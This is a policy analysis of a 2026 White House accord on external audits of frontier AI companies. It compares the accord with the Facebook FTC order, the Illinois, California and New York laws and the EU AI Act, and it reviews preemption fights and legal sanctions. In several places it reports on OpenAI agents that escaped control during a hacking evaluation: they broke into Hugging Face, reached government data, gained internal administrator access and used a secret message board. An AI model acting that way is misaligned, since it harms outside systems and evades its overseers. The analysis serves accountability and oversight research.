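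The equivalent for AI would be to bar a company from releasing a model until its auditor had found no serious defect in its controls. A bad finding would stop a release even if the directors wanted to go ahead. But the company would have a much stronger reason to choose a lenient auditor, and a cautious auditor might never approve a release.

Meta called the FTC's action "a political stunt". In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), it objected that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year order, and that the FTC couldn't impose the changes on its own. The first objection has some merit because a new program will have gaps. But the order gave Facebook 180 days to build the program, and the six months Protiviti assessed began after that deadline.

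In its formal response, Meta (2024) said that it had addressed all of the assessor's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment supported the program's design. If so, the structure worked roughly as its designers intended, since an assessor found weaknesses and the company fixed them. But this is Meta's own account, given in its own defense.

Meta also went to court to stop the FTC from changing the order, but a federal judge ruled in November 2023 that he lacked jurisdiction. Meta then sued the FTC, arguing that the agency's combined role of prosecutor and judge was unconstitutional. In March 2024, another judge refused to halt the proceeding.

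The case timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a January 2025 decision on the agency's authority to modify the order. Twenty months after the case began, the FTC was still dealing with whether it had the power to make the changes. Andrew Ferguson, who now helps lead the task force behind the accord's deadlines, wrote a separate statement on that decision as a commissioner, so he knows how long a dispute over an assessor's findings can last.

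### The shareholder suit

Shareholders sued Facebook's directors and officers in Delaware in 2018, claiming that the defendants had knowingly let the company violate the 2012 order. They later added that Facebook had overpaid in the FTC settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled claims against officers and directors as well as the company, but that doesn't show that Facebook paid extra to protect them.

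A judge allowed the main claims to proceed in 2023. The trial began on 16 July 2025, with the shareholders seeking about $8 billion. The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement amount, made public that November, was $190 million, less than 4 percent of the FTC's penalty.

The 2012 order made the suit easier to bring, because the shareholders could accuse directors of ignoring a legal duty. The defendants planned to argue that Facebook had hired an outside firm to ensure compliance and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company. A favourable audit can therefore help directors in court even if it missed the problem. The case settled, so the court never decided how much PwC's reports protected the directors. Directors of AI companies may conclude that a clean report is useful, which would give them a reason to prefer an undemanding auditor.

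### How much one case can show

The Facebook case shows that a company can receive favourable control reports and still have serious failures. It also shows that a founder with most of the votes can accept limits on his power to remove directors, at least when a regulator insists. Alphabet and SpaceX could adopt similar limits, though neither faces the same pressure.

The case can't show whether the privacy committee made users safer, because the committee began at the same time as the $5 billion penalty, a new assessor, a rebuilt privacy program and far more public attention. Most of what outsiders know about the committee's work comes from Protti's letter, which gives the number of meetings but no example of the directors overruling a manager.

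The case also doesn't predict how the accord will turn out. Facebook's assessor had guaranteed access, and the FTC could demand its files and seek fines. An auditor under the accord has neither guaranteed access nor a regulator with those powers behind it, so similar results are unlikely. But Facebook accepted its committee to settle a case, while the six AI companies volunteered, and some of them may want to hear bad news early.

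The order lasts until at least April 2040, so Meta will keep its privacy committee whatever happens to the accord. Meta could amend its charter again to give the same protection to any directors it appoints to oversee its AI models.

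## What do AI laws require that the accord does not?

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier AI companies to have an outside audit every year, starting in 2028. California and New York require companies to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents or face fines, but neither requires them to hire an auditor. In the European Union, a public regulator can examine a model itself and take it off the market. The accord gives nobody outside the companies powers like these, though it calls for auditors a year earlier than Illinois does.

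The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Outside audit required? | Who selects the auditor | Independence rules | Who receives the report | What is published | Penalty | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Promised, with no set interval | The company | "Independent", with no definition | The board committee | Nothing required | None | Auditor due 31 December 2026 |
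| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year | The company | Must be an independent third party | Set by the act's reporting rules | Safety framework, reports on new models, audit results under the act's publication rules | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | No | – | – | – | Safety framework, reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
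| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that verify or audit AI | No | The client | Conflict-of-interest rules in AB 1405 as drafted | The client | A register of auditors | None for a developer that skips an audit | Signed in autumn 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No | – | – | – | Safety framework, reports on new models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
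| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Outside evaluation of models under the code, with exceptions | The company; the Commission can also appoint its own experts | The code asks for qualified, independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

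### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes as companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All six signatories of the accord exceed the revenue threshold. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so the law covers it only if it also trains a model using that much computation.

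LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the main duties, which build on one another:

1. The company writes a safety framework, publishes it, puts it into practice and updates it every year. The framework has to cover the assessment of catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of models that the company uses only internally.
2. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, the company publishes a report on it.
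3. Every year from 2028, an independent third party audits the company. The act regulates the auditor's access.
4. The act also regulates how the company reports, keeps and publishes the results.

Two of the biggest gaps in the accord are auditors' access and publication. In Illinois in 2028, OpenAI or Google may be breaking the law if its auditor can't see the test logs. Under the accord, the auditor can only complain to the committee.

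But the company still picks and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Nothing in the summaries of the Illinois law resembles random assignment, a central fund or back-checks.

The audit also tests whether the company followed a framework that it wrote itself. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run risky tests on a closed network with the filter on. If the auditor found that the filter was off in three of forty tests, that would be evidence of a legal violation. If the framework requires only "appropriate containment", the auditor has much less to test, and the company can argue that using the filter in 37 of 40 tests was appropriate. The law therefore gives companies a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. The first yearly update after the audits begin will be a good time to look for such changes.

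According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Illinois also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to its emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies must regularly send the agency summaries of how they assess the risks of internal use.

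Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that the audit duty begins a year later. So unless Congress acts, any outside audits of these companies' safety controls in the United States will be voluntary throughout 2027. Illinois will have some experience to draw on if the accord's auditors do careful work that year, but careless auditors may carry their habits into the mandatory audits.

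### California

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly two years before the accord. The auditor would have examined the company's internal controls, including whether it had put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough power. The company would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and show the full one to the attorney general on request. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and could give the public a false sense of security.

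Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess its risks and safeguards, and the report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither SB 53 nor the New York law requires a yearly audit.

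SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company can break the law by ignoring it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing this by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. An auditor with access to the release decision could have reported which safeguards were in place and what OpenAI's staff thought the rule meant at the time. Without an auditor, outsiders had to rely on the published framework, the published report on the model and the two sides' conflicting interpretations.

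SB 53 also gives directors some information that the accord doesn't guarantee them. A large developer must have an anonymous channel through which employees can report dangers, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. The engineer who knows that three tests are missing from the auditor's list could use this channel.

The law protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not list outside assessors, so an engineer at OpenAI who reports the same danger to METR or Apollo Research can't rely on this protection. This makes the terms each company sets for conversations with assessors more important.

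California's incident rule would probably have missed much of what happened in the summer of 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A loss of control over a model or a theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts without an injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

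During an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anybody. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' secret message board was reportable deception. The Illinois definitions closely match California's, so Illinois's shorter deadline may not help with a break-in like this. The accord's clause against hacking is broader than either law in this respect, because it covers any unintended access to another system, however little harm it does.

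The two laws that California added in autumn 2026 regulate AI auditors. Crowell & Moring describe them as creating a process for validating AI auditors, and compare this with the accord's call for an independent one. AB 1405 sets up a public register. The 2025 draft required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, limited their conflicts of interest, and gave the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813 covers private organisations that verify AI systems with the state's approval. Its first version would have given developers who obtained a certificate a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and damage. Critics saw this as a way to buy protection.

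Neither law gives an auditor a right to enter a frontier AI company, so their effect depends on someone else requiring or promising an audit. The laws could still help the accord, because a committee choosing an auditor could insist on one from the register, and anyone could then check who that auditor is. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that any auditor validated by California had done a frontier audit.

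### New York

The RAISE Act has produced nothing yet because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, which they did in early 2026. An early draft required a yearly outside audit, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

New York's law is now mostly the same as California's, but with a shorter reporting deadline and a dedicated regulator. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and share the cost of running it. The office can write rules, so New York could ask for more information later without passing a new law.

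This compulsory funding resembles the PCAOB's, and the office could use it to hire people who understand the reports it receives. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts documents that developers create themselves with independent verification in Illinois. A regulator that has only the developer's documents can notice when two of them contradict each other, but it will have trouble noticing a test that both omit.

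### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

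The requirement that outsiders do the evaluating comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, not the act itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

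Under the code, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk as well as testing it itself. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe enough, under criteria in the code.
- The company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

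The second exception could matter because few teams can evaluate a frontier model. It also benefits a company whose terms are too unattractive for any qualified team to accept, unless the regulator asks why the search failed.

The company includes the evaluators' reports in a larger report on the model, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This is the clearest difference from the accord, under which the report goes only to the board. Under the code, companies are also expected to give oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another independent body, and to have someone assure that body that the safeguards are adequate. A company could use a single committee to meet both this expectation and the accord's.

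The EU code deals mainly with models, so an outside evaluator might confirm that a model can break into other systems without checking whether the filter was on last month, which the accord's auditor would check. A company that has evaluated its models for the EU has therefore not done the accord's audit, although the two overlap when an evaluator tests a safeguard.

The code's incident reporting rules are stricter than California's. A company has five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It is less clear how these rules apply to an experimental model that the company never put on the European market, like some of those that attacked Hugging Face.

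Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act against these companies. It can proceed in stages:

1. Request documents and information. A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.
2. Evaluate the model, if the documents aren't enough or there are signs of a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including to source code.
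3. Require the company to comply or to reduce a risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum fine is $3 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a court would need to find 3,000 violations to reach the same sum. During the third stage, a company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding, in which case breaking a promise like the ones in the accord would be punishable by a fine.

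The Commission can use these powers without relying on an auditor chosen by the company, but it needs enough skilled staff to do so. As of early December 2026, no fine, restriction or recall involving a general-purpose model under the AI Act is publicly known. The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office is investigating several companies or none.

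### What public authorities have enforced so far

The most important American case over the break-ins rests mainly on laws much older than frontier AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. His office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued the company on 16 November. Reuters called it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

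The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's business and the nonprofit foundation that controls it as defendants. Its heading cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which a state can use against conduct that harms a whole community, such as pollution.

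Under the first law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". An auditor could have checked directly, and in advance, whether OpenAI was following those policies. A breach of another statute can also count as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

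California argues in its nuisance claim that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article also lists other incidents from the complaint, including one in which OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026 and another in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

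California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 known losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted misleading statements or the people who saw them. An order on testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

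OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, the independent reports it had allowed, and its stronger safeguards. He has a point about other laboratories, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but that doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public. No court has ruled on either claim.

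The case also shows how hard it is for a state to learn what happened inside a company. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes obstruction of the state's investigations as a central accusation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

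If yearly audits had already existed, the state could have asked for a dated report by someone who had seen the logs, and the company would have found it harder to answer with blog posts. But the possibility that a state might ask for these reports could also make companies more careful about what they let an auditor write down.

Other state suits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT does to its users. Florida sued in June 2026 under its deceptive practices law and for negligence, product liability and nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which California does not do in its own. In October a bipartisan group of eight states filed suits alleging that ChatGPT had coached users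 to harm themselves or others. These suits show that states are willing to use general consumer law while the new AI laws are still untried, but they don't test whether a company's safety controls work.

At the federal level, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord was signed, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries without a special AI law. It has published little about the investigation, and no charges are publicly known. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the task force that set the accord's deadlines with the same companies. He could use what the FTC learns to ask for better audits, or find it awkward to bring a case against companies whose cooperation the task force needs.

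SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and no penalty under it is publicly known. Companies may be complying, or the attorney general may find the older laws easier to use. The narrow definition of an incident makes the second explanation plausible.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to pre-empt state AI laws, so far without a statute to rely on. Companies that sell one model in 50 states have a reasonable case for a single set of rules. The dispute is over whether Congress would replace the duties that states impose with equally strong ones or with very little.

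The first step was Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main tools: a Justice Department task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard, writing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). On its face, such a ban would end the Illinois audits, because they concern how companies develop models.

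In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a federal scheme would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

An executive order or policy statement can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI for the Illinois audit requirement to conflict with. But a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Colorado was facing suits from the Justice Department and xAI, which later signed the accord, when it replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices. Illinois's audits don't start for more than a year, so the state could face similar pressure before then.

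Congress has clearer power, and its proposals have changed a lot within six months. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required stricter audits than Illinois does. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Violations would have cost up to $1 million a day. The audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

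The two then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three areas are the main subjects of the Illinois, California and New York laws.

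Whether the Illinois audit requirement survives would probably depend on the meaning of "new." If it means obligations that a state adopts after the federal act, the requirement survives, because Pritzker signed it in July 2026. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, or one that hasn't started to apply, companies could argue that the 2028 audits are void, and they would have good reason to do so before paying for the first one.

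On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that takes the opposite approach. The clause would override state laws weaker than the federal act but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human input. By the end of November, she had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

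A federal floor would let Illinois keep its audit, but someone would have to decide whether the state or federal audit is more protective. A federal audit every six months with a confidential report might find more defects than a yearly one with a public report, but the public would learn less from it. Companies could use that uncertainty to challenge the state requirement. They might also prefer to satisfy both laws with one audit, if both allow the same auditor and criteria.

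Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, replied that companies need a consistent national standard and warned that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. His objection is weak against the Illinois audit, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger if several states each required their own audit of the same controls.

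Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January, which makes a bill that simply cancels the state audits less likely. They can't easily pass a strong federal audit requirement, because Trump can veto it. Until Congress acts, the Illinois audit duty stands, and companies have to prepare for January 2028 without knowing whether the duty will still apply then.

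## What happens if a company breaks a voluntary promise to be audited?

The accord sets no penalty for a company that never hires an auditor. Trump called the document "morally binding", but The National Law Review notes that the accord gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. A company that misses one of the December 2026 deadlines faces no penalty either (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

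A company that breaks its promise to be audited can still face consequences under older laws, because it made the promise in public. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists deception suits, securities enforcement, contract and procurement terms, insurance, and the standard of reasonable care that courts apply after an accident. All of these depend on somebody discovering the broken promise, and most depend on the promise being worded precisely enough for a court to tell that the company broke it.

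### Is the wording definite enough to break?

AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the accord uses "should" throughout. But the accord's closing passage is firmer, with the signatories writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. The bigger problem is that what they committed to is vague.

| Promise | What would break it | Is it definite? |
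| --- | --- | --- |
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | No contract with an auditor on 1 January | Yes |
| The auditor is "independent" | Close ties between auditor and company | Only in extreme cases, because there is no definition |
| "Robust internal controls" | Having almost no controls | Hardly |
| Models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | A single break-in | Yes on its face, though a company could argue that nobody would read it as a guarantee |
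| The board committee ensures that the company fixes problems | Leaving a known problem open | Partly, because there is no deadline |
| "Aim to have" the committee meet by 31 January 2027 | Making no attempt to meet | Hardly |

The December dates are also weak because CNA took them from a White House statement about what the companies had agreed, and most of the legal claims below need a statement by the company itself. If a company repeated the dates on its own website, this problem would go away.

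Some of the signatories' other statements are much easier to disprove. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) claims that the company monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". An auditor could disprove that by finding one such deployment that was unmonitored. But the same post says only that the board's Safety and Security Committee "may" oversee the company's safety decisions, a statement that is almost impossible to break.

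### Deception claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect a choice such as whether to buy. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can sue under section 5.

The signatories' public statements have made materiality easier to prove. They wrote in the accord about building "trust with customers and the public", and Zuckerberg posted the next day that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal.

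A broken promise is harder to prove deceptive than a false statement of fact. If a company announces that it has hired an auditor when it hasn't, the claim is false. But if it promises to hire one and misses the deadline, it can reply that it intended to keep the promise and that negotiations took longer than expected. This defence gets weaker the longer the company neither acts on the promise nor withdraws it.

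In 2014 the FTC brought a case against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every seal holder once a year, but according to the FTC, it skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Its claim was easy to test because it specified how often the checks would happen, which the accord does not.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 it has had more trouble winning refunds for customers. It usually gets an order that the company must obey for 20 years, and the company can be fined for breaking it, as Facebook was. A company could therefore skip its audit once without paying a fine, but the order could make later audits compulsory, which the accord can't do.

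The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the chance of an FTC case gives the accord enough "teeth" to deter bad actors. It also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from being sued. Nobody has answered either question. The task force that set the December dates may do so, because its job includes considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

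State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, which often allow penalties for a first violation. In California, private customers can also sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the deception. A customer who suffered no harm from the missing audit would struggle to show such a loss, unless they could prove they paid more for the model because of the promise.

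*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) shows that a company's account of its own conduct can count as advertising. An activist sued Nike over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, drawing on a leaked audit that Nike had commissioned. California's supreme court let the case proceed, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. The activist couldn't bring the same case today because he hadn't lost any money himself.

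A company could also make the promise enforceable by writing the audit into the safety framework that it must follow under California's SB 53. Skipping the audit would then break state law unless the company first changed the framework.

### Securities claims

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, covers both public and private share sales. It applies to Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic, which have all sold shares to the public, and to OpenAI, which has sold them privately. An investor who sues under the rule must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, that it knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the investor lost money as a result. The SEC can enforce the rule without proving a loss.

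People who buy shares in a company's initial public offering have an easier case. If the prospectus contains a material falsehood, they can sue the company without showing that anybody meant to mislead them. Anything Anthropic wrote about outside evaluation in its prospectus therefore creates more legal risk for the company than the accord does.

Missing a deadline would rarely be enough by itself to make a company liable for misleading investors. Federal law protects companies' statements about their plans if the companies warn investors of what might go wrong, though not in an initial public offering. Courts also dismiss claims about vague statements. The SEC sued SolarWinds after the hack of its customers, and in July 2024 a federal judge let the agency pursue a claim over a website statement that described specific password and access rules. He dismissed claims over general assurances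 in blog posts and press releases. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The phrase "robust internal controls" reads more like those general assurances than like the specific rules on SolarWinds's website.

The SEC accused the Brazilian mining company Vale of manipulating safety audits of one of its dams and then assuring investors that auditors had certified it as stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. An AI company would risk a similar case if it hid test logs from its auditor to get a clean report and then advertised the report. The risk would be lower for a company that hired no auditor and said nothing about it.

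That could change if the SEC made companies describe the arrangement. Its Investor Advisory Committee recommended in 2025 that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies would then have to say in official filings whether they have the accord's board committee, and a false statement there is legally risky.

### Customers, the government and insurers

A customer can enforce the promise only if it is in the customer's own contract. A bank could require its AI supplier to complete an audit by a certain date and hand over the report. To win damages, the bank would have to prove how much it lost because the audit was missing. That might be nothing, and software contracts usually cap damages. The right to cancel the contract is more useful. Arnold & Porter expects that contracts could extend the commitments to companies that never signed the accord.

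As a customer, the federal government could do the same, and it has a stronger law to use. If an agency made the audit a condition of a contract and the company falsely certified that it had complied, the False Claims Act would let the government recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The government would have to prove that the company knew the certification was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay.

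An employee can bring such a case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules, and the former employee who sued received $2.61 million. Procurement is probably the most promising indirect sanction, because people inside the company can earn money by revealing what outsiders can't see. But there has been no public sign that any agency has written the accord's audits into a contract.

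Officials can also punish a company informally, by withholding contracts or restricting its exports. The Cato Institute warns that the accord doesn't limit such methods and so leaves the executive wide latitude to act against companies with little justification. A company that had angered the administration could lose business over a late audit while a favoured one went unpunished for the same delay.

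An insurer can ask about audits before it sells a policy. If the company lies and the lie affects the insurer's decision, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Travelers, a large US insurer, sued to do this in 2022, alleging that a customer had misstated which of its systems required a second login step. The customer agreed to give up the policy. Questions on application forms are usually precise, so the accord's vagueness matters less here. But insurers have limited influence over companies this large. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a tiny fraction of the company's value, and one of the newspaper's sources disputed even that figure.

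None of these sanctions directly helps an outsider harmed by a model, such as Hugging Face. An outsider would most likely sue for negligence. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Courts often look at what an industry considers good practice. The six signatories have written that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so they would find it awkward to argue that a careful company could do without them. The plaintiff would still have to show that an audit would probably have found the fault in time.

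### Reputation and the record of earlier AI promises

A company that breaks its promise can damage its reputation even if no one proves the breach or goes to court. Customers can leave, researchers can resign, and journalists can ask questions. But the public can't punish a broken promise it doesn't know about, and the accord lets companies keep their audits secret. Earlier AI promises relied almost entirely on reputation, and companies kept them unevenly.

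Five of the accord's six signatories, all but xAI, had already made safety promises to the Biden administration in 2023. Those promises, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), were meant to stay in effect until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", so a change of president didn't end them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for conduct that a company had made public.

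The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. A company that kept its promise but published nothing about it would score the same as one that broke it, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The study also can't show whether companies did more because they had promised to, since some would have tested their models anyway. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they keep such commitments, in a form that others can verify. An outside audit could do this for security without revealing the details, but only if the company published the conclusion.

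At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The commitments' section on accountability calls for companies to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" internally, but it doesn't name anyone outside the companies to whom they would answer.

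Most of the leading companies published frameworks, which suggests that a promise to deliver something specific by a set date can work without a penalty. But xAI published only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and took until August. Later that month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

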